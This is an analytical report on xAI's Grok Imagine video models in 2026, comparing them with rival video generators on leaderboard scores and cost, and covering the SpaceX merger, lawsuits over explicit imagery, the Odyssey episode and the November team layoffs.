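Kling 3.0 made clips of up to 15 seconds that could contain several shots, such as a conversation that cut between the speakers, according to Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches 3.0 Model* (2026). The longer films that xAI promoted in February consisted of many separate clips. Kling's characters could also speak five languages, even different ones in the same scene, and Kuaishou promised that signs and logos would stay readable.

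Kuaishou said Kling had generated more than 600 million videos since June 2024. xAI had just reported twice as many for a single month, though the two companies may count differently.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, presented Seedance 2.0 on February 12. Besides a written prompt, users could supply up to nine pictures, three video clips and three audio clips, and tell the model what to take from each. In one example from ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), the model turned four pictures, showing a storyboard, a character, a setting and the props, into a 15-second film with several shots. It also produced stereo sound. ByteDance acknowledged weaknesses, including occasional distorted sound, errors in written text and trouble keeping several characters consistent.

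ByteDance required identity verification or legal permission to use a real person's portrait as a reference. Its editing app CapCut blocked all pictures with real faces, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. In January, X users had Grok alter photos of strangers without needing such permission.

The same article listed a price of 30 cents per second at 720p through the reseller Higgsfield.ai, more than four times xAI's 7 cents. Arena did not add Seedance 2.0 until April 21, so version 1.0 faced no competition from it there for more than two months.

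### OpenAI closes Sora

On March 24, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, less than six months after launching Sora 2. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the decision covered the app, the website and the API. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gave April 26 as the closing date for the app and website and September 24 for the API.

OpenAI decided to shut down its Sora video app mainly because it was short of computing power. The company said it had to make trade-offs on products that need a lot of computation, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*. The Sora researchers would continue to work on simulating the physical world to help develop robots. Axios added that OpenAI was focusing on business products because of growing competition from Anthropic and Google.

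Sora was also losing popularity, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. A month later, Tangermann summarized another Journal account in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*. According to that account, OpenAI wanted the computing power for its coding and business products, and neither the bills nor the copyright claims against Sora were the deciding factor. These explanations are compatible, since an app that is losing popularity while using scarce chips is an obvious one to cut.

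The closure removed one of the two rivals xAI had chosen for its January comparison. Grok Imagine had looked especially good against Sora 2 Pro, which cost about seven times as much per minute and took about four times as long to produce a clip. After September, developers could no longer buy Sora 2 Pro from OpenAI, so that comparison no longer helped anyone choose a model.

OpenAI's exit supports xAI's argument that cost matters in video, though xAI may have been under pressure too, since it had ended free access to Imagine five days earlier. The exit doesn't show that Grok Imagine had beaten Sora, because OpenAI's explanation didn't concern the quality of xAI's model.

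### HappyHorse-1.0 and Gemini Omni Flash

In spring 2026, an unknown model called HappyHorse-1.0 took first place in Artificial Analysis's text-to-video ranking. The ranking uses blind votes, so the model's anonymity gave it no advantage. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, then confirmed that it had made the model, according to Dao Insights' *HappyHorse 1.0*.

Developers could use HappyHorse from April 27, according to *Alibaba Launches HappyHorse-1.0* (van Weelie, 2026). The model has 15 billion parameters and generates picture and sound in a single pass. LTX-2 has 19 billion parameters but ranked far below HappyHorse, so size alone does not explain the difference in ranking.

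Google's Gemini Omni Flash followed in May. Arena added it to the text-to-video ranking on June 11 and to the video editing ranking on June 30.

The next table shows how many points each of the four rivals was ahead of version 1.0 in Artificial Analysis's rankings. The text-to-video figures come from the June rankings, and the image-to-video figures from the *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in August. In the rankings with sound, chance alone could explain a difference of up to about 10 to 13 points.

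| Model | Announced or released | Text-to-video with sound | Text-to-video, silent | Image-to-video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 Pro, 1080p | February 4 | +15 | +17 | −4 |
| Seedance 2.0, 720p | February 12 | +133 | +40 | +115 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | April | +133 | +124 | +8 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | May | Not yet ranked | Not yet ranked | +106 |

Kling 3.0 was only slightly better than Grok Imagine 1.0 at making video from text, and no better at animating a picture. Artificial Analysis listed it at $20.16 a minute, almost five times Grok Imagine's price. Its multi-shot clips may have been worth the price to a filmmaker, but voters comparing short clips gave it little credit for them.

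Seedance 2.0 was the first model to clearly beat version 1.0. Its lead was more than three times as large when voters could hear the clips as when they couldn't, so its soundtracks probably won it many votes. Its motion was good too, as the fast version had moved objects most accurately in Jain and Wu's physics test.

HappyHorse's lead was about the same with or without sound, which suggests that voters preferred its visuals. The lead almost disappeared when both models started from the same image, so HappyHorse may have been better at composing a scene than at animating one.

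Gemini Omni Flash posed a different threat because it was cheap. Artificial Analysis listed it at $6.00 a minute, a quarter of the $24.00 for Google's Veo 3.1. Version 1.0 still cost less, at $4.20, but developers could now get much better results from Google for $1.80 more per minute.

### Longer clips from version 1.0

xAI meanwhile added functions to version 1.0. The most useful was extension, which can lengthen a 15-second clip to 25 seconds. Google had offered something similar for Veo 3.1 since October 2025, so xAI was catching up.

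The infrastructure company Cloudflare, which gives developers access to the model, publishes a description from xAI that lists extension as well as generation and editing. The description also lists the first app's normal, fun and custom modes, but not "spicy".

### Grok Imagine Video 1.5

On June 3, xAI released a preview of its next video model to developers. According to xAI's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview* (2026), the model turned a still image into video at up to 720p. Unlike version 1.0, it could not yet make a video from text alone. Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview* gives the clip length as 1 to 15 seconds. The maximum clip length and resolution were no higher than version 1.0's, so any improvement had to be in quality.

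xAI recommended the preview for longer scenes. Users could prepare the opening picture of each shot, animate it and join the results. This gave them control over how every shot began, though they had to do the planning that Kling 3.0 did automatically.

The general release followed on June 16. Developers got the full model, and app users got a faster version called Video 1.5 Fast. xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) promised less warping, objects that moved with more believable weight, clearer speech that matched the picture better, and sound effects that came at the right moment. xAI supplied an Odyssey trailer as a demonstration but no measurements of physics or lip movement.

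xAI did publish speed figures. Video 1.5 Fast made a six-second 720p clip in about 25 seconds, while the previous model needed more than 40. xAI described this as almost twice as fast. Cutting the time from 40 seconds to 25 makes the model 1.6 times as fast, so the description is accurate only if the older model often took well over 40 seconds.

OpenRouter's median time for version 1.0 was under 23 seconds in late November, so much of the wait app users had experienced may have come from busy servers or the app's settings. xAI also began to let users run several prompts at once. For someone who needs many attempts, this can save more time than a faster model.

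Version 1.5 cost twice as much as version 1.0. Artificial Analysis listed it in August at $8.40 a minute, so ten attempts at a 10-second clip cost $14 instead of $7. Google charged less for Gemini Omni Flash, which also ranked higher, so version 1.5 lacked the price advantage over Google that version 1.0 had at launch.

### Video from text, in two steps

Version 1.5 gained text-to-video on July 31, more than six weeks after its general release. xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026) also announced 1080p video, which version 1.0 had never offered. Both were available immediately in the apps and the API.

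The new text-to-video function combines two models. If a user asks for a kettle that begins to whistle, the image generator draws the kettle and the video model then animates the picture. xAI added this explanation to its documentation in early August, as Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) recorded. Developers send one request and never receive the intermediate picture. To check the kettle before paying for the video, they have to generate the picture separately and then ask the video model to animate it.

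Grok Imagine 0.1 worked in the same order in August 2025, except that users chose the picture themselves. This design lets xAI improve text-to-video just by replacing the image generator, but the still has to suit the whole clip. If a cook is supposed to walk in and lift the kettle after five seconds, the image generator has to leave the cook out, and the video model has to create the cook's appearance later.

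The July update also let users guide the model with up to seven reference pictures, such as one of a person and one of a podcast studio. The user can then keep the person and change the studio, or the reverse. According to Tech Dev Notes, xAI limited clips made this way to 720p. Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 had offered reference pictures since February.

Users could also assign voices to characters so that each character sounded the same from one clip to the next. At first, xAI offered this only in the United States and, among developers, only to trusted partners. A few days later, it made its preset voices generally available but still let only trusted partners supply their own recordings. This restriction made it harder to combine a real person's face with a copy of their voice.

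On September 5, xAI released an agent for version 1.5 on the web and in its phone apps. The agent could plan and carry out several steps by itself. According to BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5*, it was meant to tell more coherent stories and keep scenes consistent across several shots. BASENOR called xAI's new Image 2.0 model the "underlying generation engine", but given how xAI describes its text-to-video process, Image 2.0 more likely draws the stills that the video model animates.

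### How much better version 1.5 was

The two voting sites allow four comparisons between the versions. The last column is the share of votes that the rating gap predicts for version 1.5.

| Ranking | Version 1.5 | Version 1.0 | Gap | Expected share for 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-video with sound (Arena, late 2026) | 1453 | 1410 | 43 | 56% |
| Image-to-video with sound (Artificial Analysis, August) | 1111 | 1076 | 35 | 55% |
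| Image-to-video, silent (Artificial Analysis, August) | 1328 | 1325 | 3 | 50% |
| Text-to-video with sound (Arena, December 1) | 1487 | 1340 | 147 | 70% |

When voters could hear the clips, ratings on the two sites showed nearly the same modest improvement in image-to-video. The gap on Artificial Analysis is 35 points, with a margin of error of about ±10, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

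Without sound, the improvement almost disappeared. Artificial Analysis did not give margins of error for the two silent scores, but if they were similar to those with sound, the true difference is very unlikely to exceed 13 points. Voters therefore seem to have noticed the better audio far more than the better motion.

This does not disprove xAI's claim about physics. Jain and Wu's test suggested that a convincing picture can hide large errors in movement, so voters could overlook it when those errors are corrected. The rankings with and without sound may also use different starting pictures. But someone who added music later and did not need 1080p had little reason to pay twice as much for version 1.5.

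The 147-point gap in text-to-video is much larger, but it is not an equal comparison of two video models, because the version 1.5 that Arena added to this ranking on September 5 was the agent. Its score reflects the image generator and the agent's planning as well as the video model, and a good opening image can win votes before anything moves. The result is still useful to people who only write a prompt, because they judge the finished clip.

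Newer models soon outranked version 1.5 as well. In August, Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth in image-to-video with sound. By October it had fallen to ninth, and the ranking no longer included version 1.0. Seven of the eight models above version 1.5 were at least 54 points ahead. MiniMax H3, whose parameters anyone can download, ranked first. FLUX 3 Max, which cost $2.55 a minute, ranked second. It belongs to the same family as the model that generated Grok's images in 2024.

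The October ranking lists version 1.5 at $15.00 a minute, compared with $8.40 in August. The higher figure is probably the price for 1080p rather than a price increase, because late in the year Arena put the median cost of a 720p video from version 1.5 at $1.12, which is exactly eight seconds at the August rate of 14 cents a second. At that price, 1080p video cost more than three times as much per minute as video from version 1.0.

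### The standings on December 1

By December 1, Arena had collected 983,988 votes on 51 text-to-video models. The table shows the models most relevant to version 1.0 and the share of votes each is expected to win against it.

| Rank | Model | Score | Median cost per video | Expected share against version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1541 | $0.70 | 76% |
| 3 | Gemini Omni Flash | 1511 | $1.00 | 73% |
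| 4 | Kling 4.0 | 1505 | $1.54 | 72% |
| 5 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1487 | $0.96 | 70% |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0, 720p | 1480 | $1.66 | 69% |
| 13 | HappyHorse-1.0 | 1428 | $1.40 | 62% |
| 14 | Sora 2 Pro | 1368 | $0.80 | 54% |
| 15 | Veo 3.1 | 1364 | $3.20 | 53% |
| Below 15 | Grok Imagine 1.0, 720p | 1340 | $0.56 | – |

The leader, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, is 201 points ahead of version 1.0 (1541 − 1340), so it would win about three in four votes against it, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−201/400)) ≈ 0.76.

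The models xAI had compared itself with in January had fallen almost as far as version 1.0. Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 were still slightly ahead of it, but Google's top model would beat each of them in about 73% of votes. All three belonged to an older generation by then, and the small differences between them that had mattered in February no longer decided which model was best.

In December, ten months after its release, version 1.0 was still on the Pareto frontier of Arena's chart of score against cost, meaning that no other model in the chart was both better and cheaper. Every higher-scoring model cost more than 56 cents per video. Version 1.5 was not on the frontier, because Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash scored higher and cost 26 cents less. The chart covers only 29 of the 51 models, because Arena didn't have enough cost data for the rest.

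Version 1.0 was on the frontier in text-to-video, but it was not necessarily a good buy. The higher-ranked Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash cost only 14 cents more per attempt, so ten attempts cost $7.00 instead of $5.60. If it needed eight attempts where version 1.0 needed ten, the two would cost the same. The case for version 1.0 was stronger in image-to-video, where it was also on the frontier in Arena's late-2026 ranking. There it trailed the Google model by 100 points, half the gap in text-to-video, and would have won about 36% of votes between the two.

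## The SpaceX takeover and the layoffs in the Grok Imagine team

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, the day Grok Imagine 1.0 came out. There is no sign that anyone planned the two events together, and xAI had opened the video model to developers five days earlier. But SpaceX soon had other uses for its engineers and chips, and in November it dismissed most of the people who worked on Grok Imagine.

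### The merger and the first departures

SpaceX paid for xAI with its own shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company. Musk controlled both companies. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June version of its stock market filing, describes them as "entities under common control". The $250 billion valuation is therefore poor evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

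Later in February, xAI laid off some employees and reorganized its developers into four main teams. One of them was Imagine, led by Guodong Zhang, who had founded xAI with Musk and ten other researchers. Zhang left in early March, as did another co-founder, Zihang Dai. SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, were auditing xAI at the time, but it is unclear whether the audit was related to the departures. By the end of March, Musk was the only founder left.

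The team kept working after Zhang left and released version 1.5 in June. Meanwhile, SpaceX put its own people in charge. Michael Nicolls, an executive at its satellite internet service Starlink, became xAI's president in April.

### What SpaceX told investors about Imagine

SpaceX went public on June 12 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. In its filings for the offering, it defined Imagine as "our image and video generation system" and reported how many images and videos the system made each month. The filings don't show what Imagine earned or cost, because SpaceX reported a single set of results for its AI segment, which combined Grok, X and the computing centers.

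In the first quarter of 2026, the segment had an operating loss of $2.47 billion on revenue of $818 million. It also accounted for $7.7 billion of the $10.1 billion that SpaceX invested in equipment and buildings that quarter.

SpaceX estimated the potential market for its AI business at $26.5 trillion, of which $22.7 trillion was for business applications. Consumer subscriptions, through which most people paid for Imagine, made up $760 billion, or about 3%. Companies tend to make generous estimates when they are selling shares, but the breakdown still indicates that SpaceX expected growth to come mainly from business customers rather than from selling video to app users.

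The filing also foreshadowed the choice SpaceX made in November. SpaceX told investors that it was pursuing software development with Cursor, which makes a programming tool, and renting "unused compute capacity" to Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. It listed the "prioritization of internal versus external compute usage" among the complications, meaning that it would have to decide which chips to keep for its own products and which to rent out.

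### Imagine as a legal risk

In April, SpaceX warned in a draft prospectus that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations into sexually abusive images, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had already blocked Grok briefly in January.

The public version of the filing listed Imagine's "spicy" mode and the chatbot's "unhinged" voice as risks, according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. SpaceX acknowledged that such features could lead to lawsuits, an advertiser backlash and "limitations on our ability to distribute or monetize our products", according to PC Gamer, but it had kept the mode. Musk had defined the limit in March: "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine." That standard doesn't account for consent,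 since a scene that is acceptable with a paid actor can be illegal with the face of someone who never agreed to it.

According to dev.ua, SpaceX also disclosed that it and some of its subsidiaries were defendants in "numerous lawsuits arising out of Grok's image generation and editing features", and promised to defend itself vigorously. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that connects these cases with more than $500 million SpaceX had set aside for possible losses in court. Probably not all of that money was for the Grok image cases, because SpaceX also faced other suits, including one over copyrighted training material.

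SpaceX told investors that it relies on Section 230 and the EU's Digital Services Act for protection when it links to, ranks, recommends or hosts material, but it did not include generating pictures among its examples.

### The Odyssey

In July 2026, Musk promised a full-length film of Homer's *Odyssey*, made with Grok Imagine, before the end of the year. It was meant to compete with Christopher Nolan's adaptation. xAI had already used an Odyssey trailer to demonstrate version 1.5 in June.

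On October 23, Grok Imagine published a seven-minute video labeled "Episode 1" and credited Wonder Studios and the director Dev Walker, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of ‘The Odyssey’* (2026). The project had been promised as a feature film but was now a series. Loupia's *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* (2026) explains that Walker and the studio edited the episode from generated footage, and that the generator makes clips of up to 15 seconds. Seven minutes requires at least 28 clips, and a two-hour film at least 480. The real numbers would be much higher because most shots in a film last only a few seconds.

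At version 1.5's list price of $8.40 a minute for 720p, seven minutes of footage costs about $59, or $590 if the makers needed ten attempts for every clip they kept. A two-hour film would cost about $10,000 with the same number of attempts. Musk could therefore afford the footage for a feature film, but someone still had to plan hundreds of shots, reject the bad ones and keep the characters recognizable from one to the next.

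Reviewers disliked the result. TechRadar called it "painfully dull" in the headline of *Elon Musk's answer to Christopher Nolan's Odyssey*, and GamesRadar+ was equally critical in *Christopher Nolan can rest easy*. In *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) saw a persistent gap between the hype around generated video and what works as cinema.

The most useful criticism came from a Belgian film blog, where Alexander (2026), in *Musks Odyssee is 7 minuten AI-slop waar Homerus van zou vloeken*, noticed that whenever one character spoke, the others stood frozen and stared into the distance until it was their turn. No one interrupted or even raised an eyebrow. This may have been a deliberate compromise to keep Grok Imagine from giving lines to the wrong characters, as it had with a group of men in an earlier test. It could also be a weakness of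 the model that the makers couldn't edit out.

Musk had invited the comparison with Nolan, so the reviewers judged the episode by a standard that no AI video had met. They complained about acting and storytelling, which votes on short clips barely measure, so version 1.5 could rank near the top of Arena and still produce a dull seven-minute episode.

### The layoffs

The cuts came two to three weeks after the episode. On November 13, news spread that SpaceX's AI group had in the past week dismissed about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine. The Information first reported the dismissals in *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, citing people familiar with the situation, and described the 60 as most of the team.

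A few employees stayed to maintain the product, which remained open to users, according to a Chinese summary of the report, 钛媒体's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*. Another Chinese outlet put the whole multimodal team, which covers pictures, sound and video, at about 70 people and noted new job postings. If that was the team's size before the roughly 60 layoffs, about ten people remained. The postings may mean the company wanted to rebuild the team in a different form, but companies also leave old postings online or hire for one project while cutting another.

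Neither Musk nor SpaceX appears to have commented publicly on the layoffs by early December, so the reported number of people dismissed and the reported reasons come from unnamed sources.

### The turn to coding

钛媒体 relayed the sources' explanation that the AI group was moving its resources to programming tools and its agent service, Grok Bot. SpaceX's public actions support this explanation well. In August, the company completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell became chief product officer of the whole AI group. In October, SpaceXSI introduced a subscription that bundled Grok and X with Cursor.

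Musk reportedly explained the purchase to Cursor's staff around August 15. He called Tesla and SpaceX dominant in their industries but said that xAI had "fallen behind", according to *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026), which summarizes an article in The Information based on five anonymous insiders. He wanted to catch up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic. OpenAI had made much the same choice when it gave up Sora in March, and at the time Musk promised to double down on video.

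### What the chips could earn elsewhere

Ten days after the layoffs, The New York Times reported a second reason to cut back on video. Musk had told staff that the money each chip earns matters most, and that companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting them out. Faisal (2026) notes in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* that the Times cited three people familiar with the matter.

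Musk also reportedly renamed the AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) writes in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that engineers who wasted chips could lose their jobs, and that Musk had sidelined Grok Imagine, among other projects. These articles repeat or build on the Times report, so they don't independently confirm it.

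SpaceX's rental of computing capacity is better documented. Anthropic's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission disclosed agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December, once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity. Google's contract is for 110,000 Nvidia chips at $920 million a month until June 2029, though the Times put the payment at roughly $800 million.

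Under its contract, Google pays about $7,300 to $8,400 a month per chip, depending on which figure is right. If each clip took five seconds on eight chips, Grok Imagine's January videos used about 19,200 chips around the clock. If SpaceX rented out that many chips at Google's rate, it would earn $140 million to $160 million a month.

| | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's payments to SpaceX, from December 2026 | $3.1 billion |
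| Google's payments to SpaceX | $800 million to $920 million |
| Revenue of SpaceX's whole AI segment, first quarter of 2026 | $273 million |
| Rental value of the chips behind January's videos (rough estimate) | $140 million to $160 million |
| All 1.9 million SuperGrok subscriptions at $30 | $57 million |

The estimate is crude because xAI never disclosed how many chips a clip needs, its chips may be older than the ones Google rents, and the paywall in March probably reduced demand. It also leaves out still images. But even if it is double the true figure, renting out the chips would have brought in more than all SuperGrok subscriptions combined, and those subscribers were paying for the chatbot too. Video was therefore a poor use of the hardware by the measure Musk reportedly gave his staff.

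Dismissing the team frees the chips it would have used to train and test new models, but not the chips the product needs whenever someone makes a video. Ethan He had said he joined xAI in 2025 for its computing power, and a year and a half later outside customers were willing to pay billions for it.

SpaceX appears to make more than half its money from its entire AI segment, which includes Grok, Cursor and X as well as the computing power it rents to the two rivals. Udinmwen attributes that share to the rentals alone, which seems to overstate how much they bring in.

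The investigations and lawsuits are not among the reported explanations. They may have made the product less attractive to develop further, especially with an EU ban on sexual deepfake generators due to start on December 2, but there is no direct evidence of this. The reviews of the *Odyssey* are an even weaker explanation, because the shift to coding had begun months before they appeared.

### Grok Imagine in early December

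Grok Imagine was still running in early December. SpaceXSI does not appear to have announced a closing date or a successor to version 1.5.

With so few people left, maintaining Grok Imagine may be a more immediate problem than adding features. The companies promised monitoring and audits in Canada, and the product has to comply with the EU's new rules. SpaceXSI has not explained who will do this work, and it is unknown whether it dismissed the people who maintained the filters.
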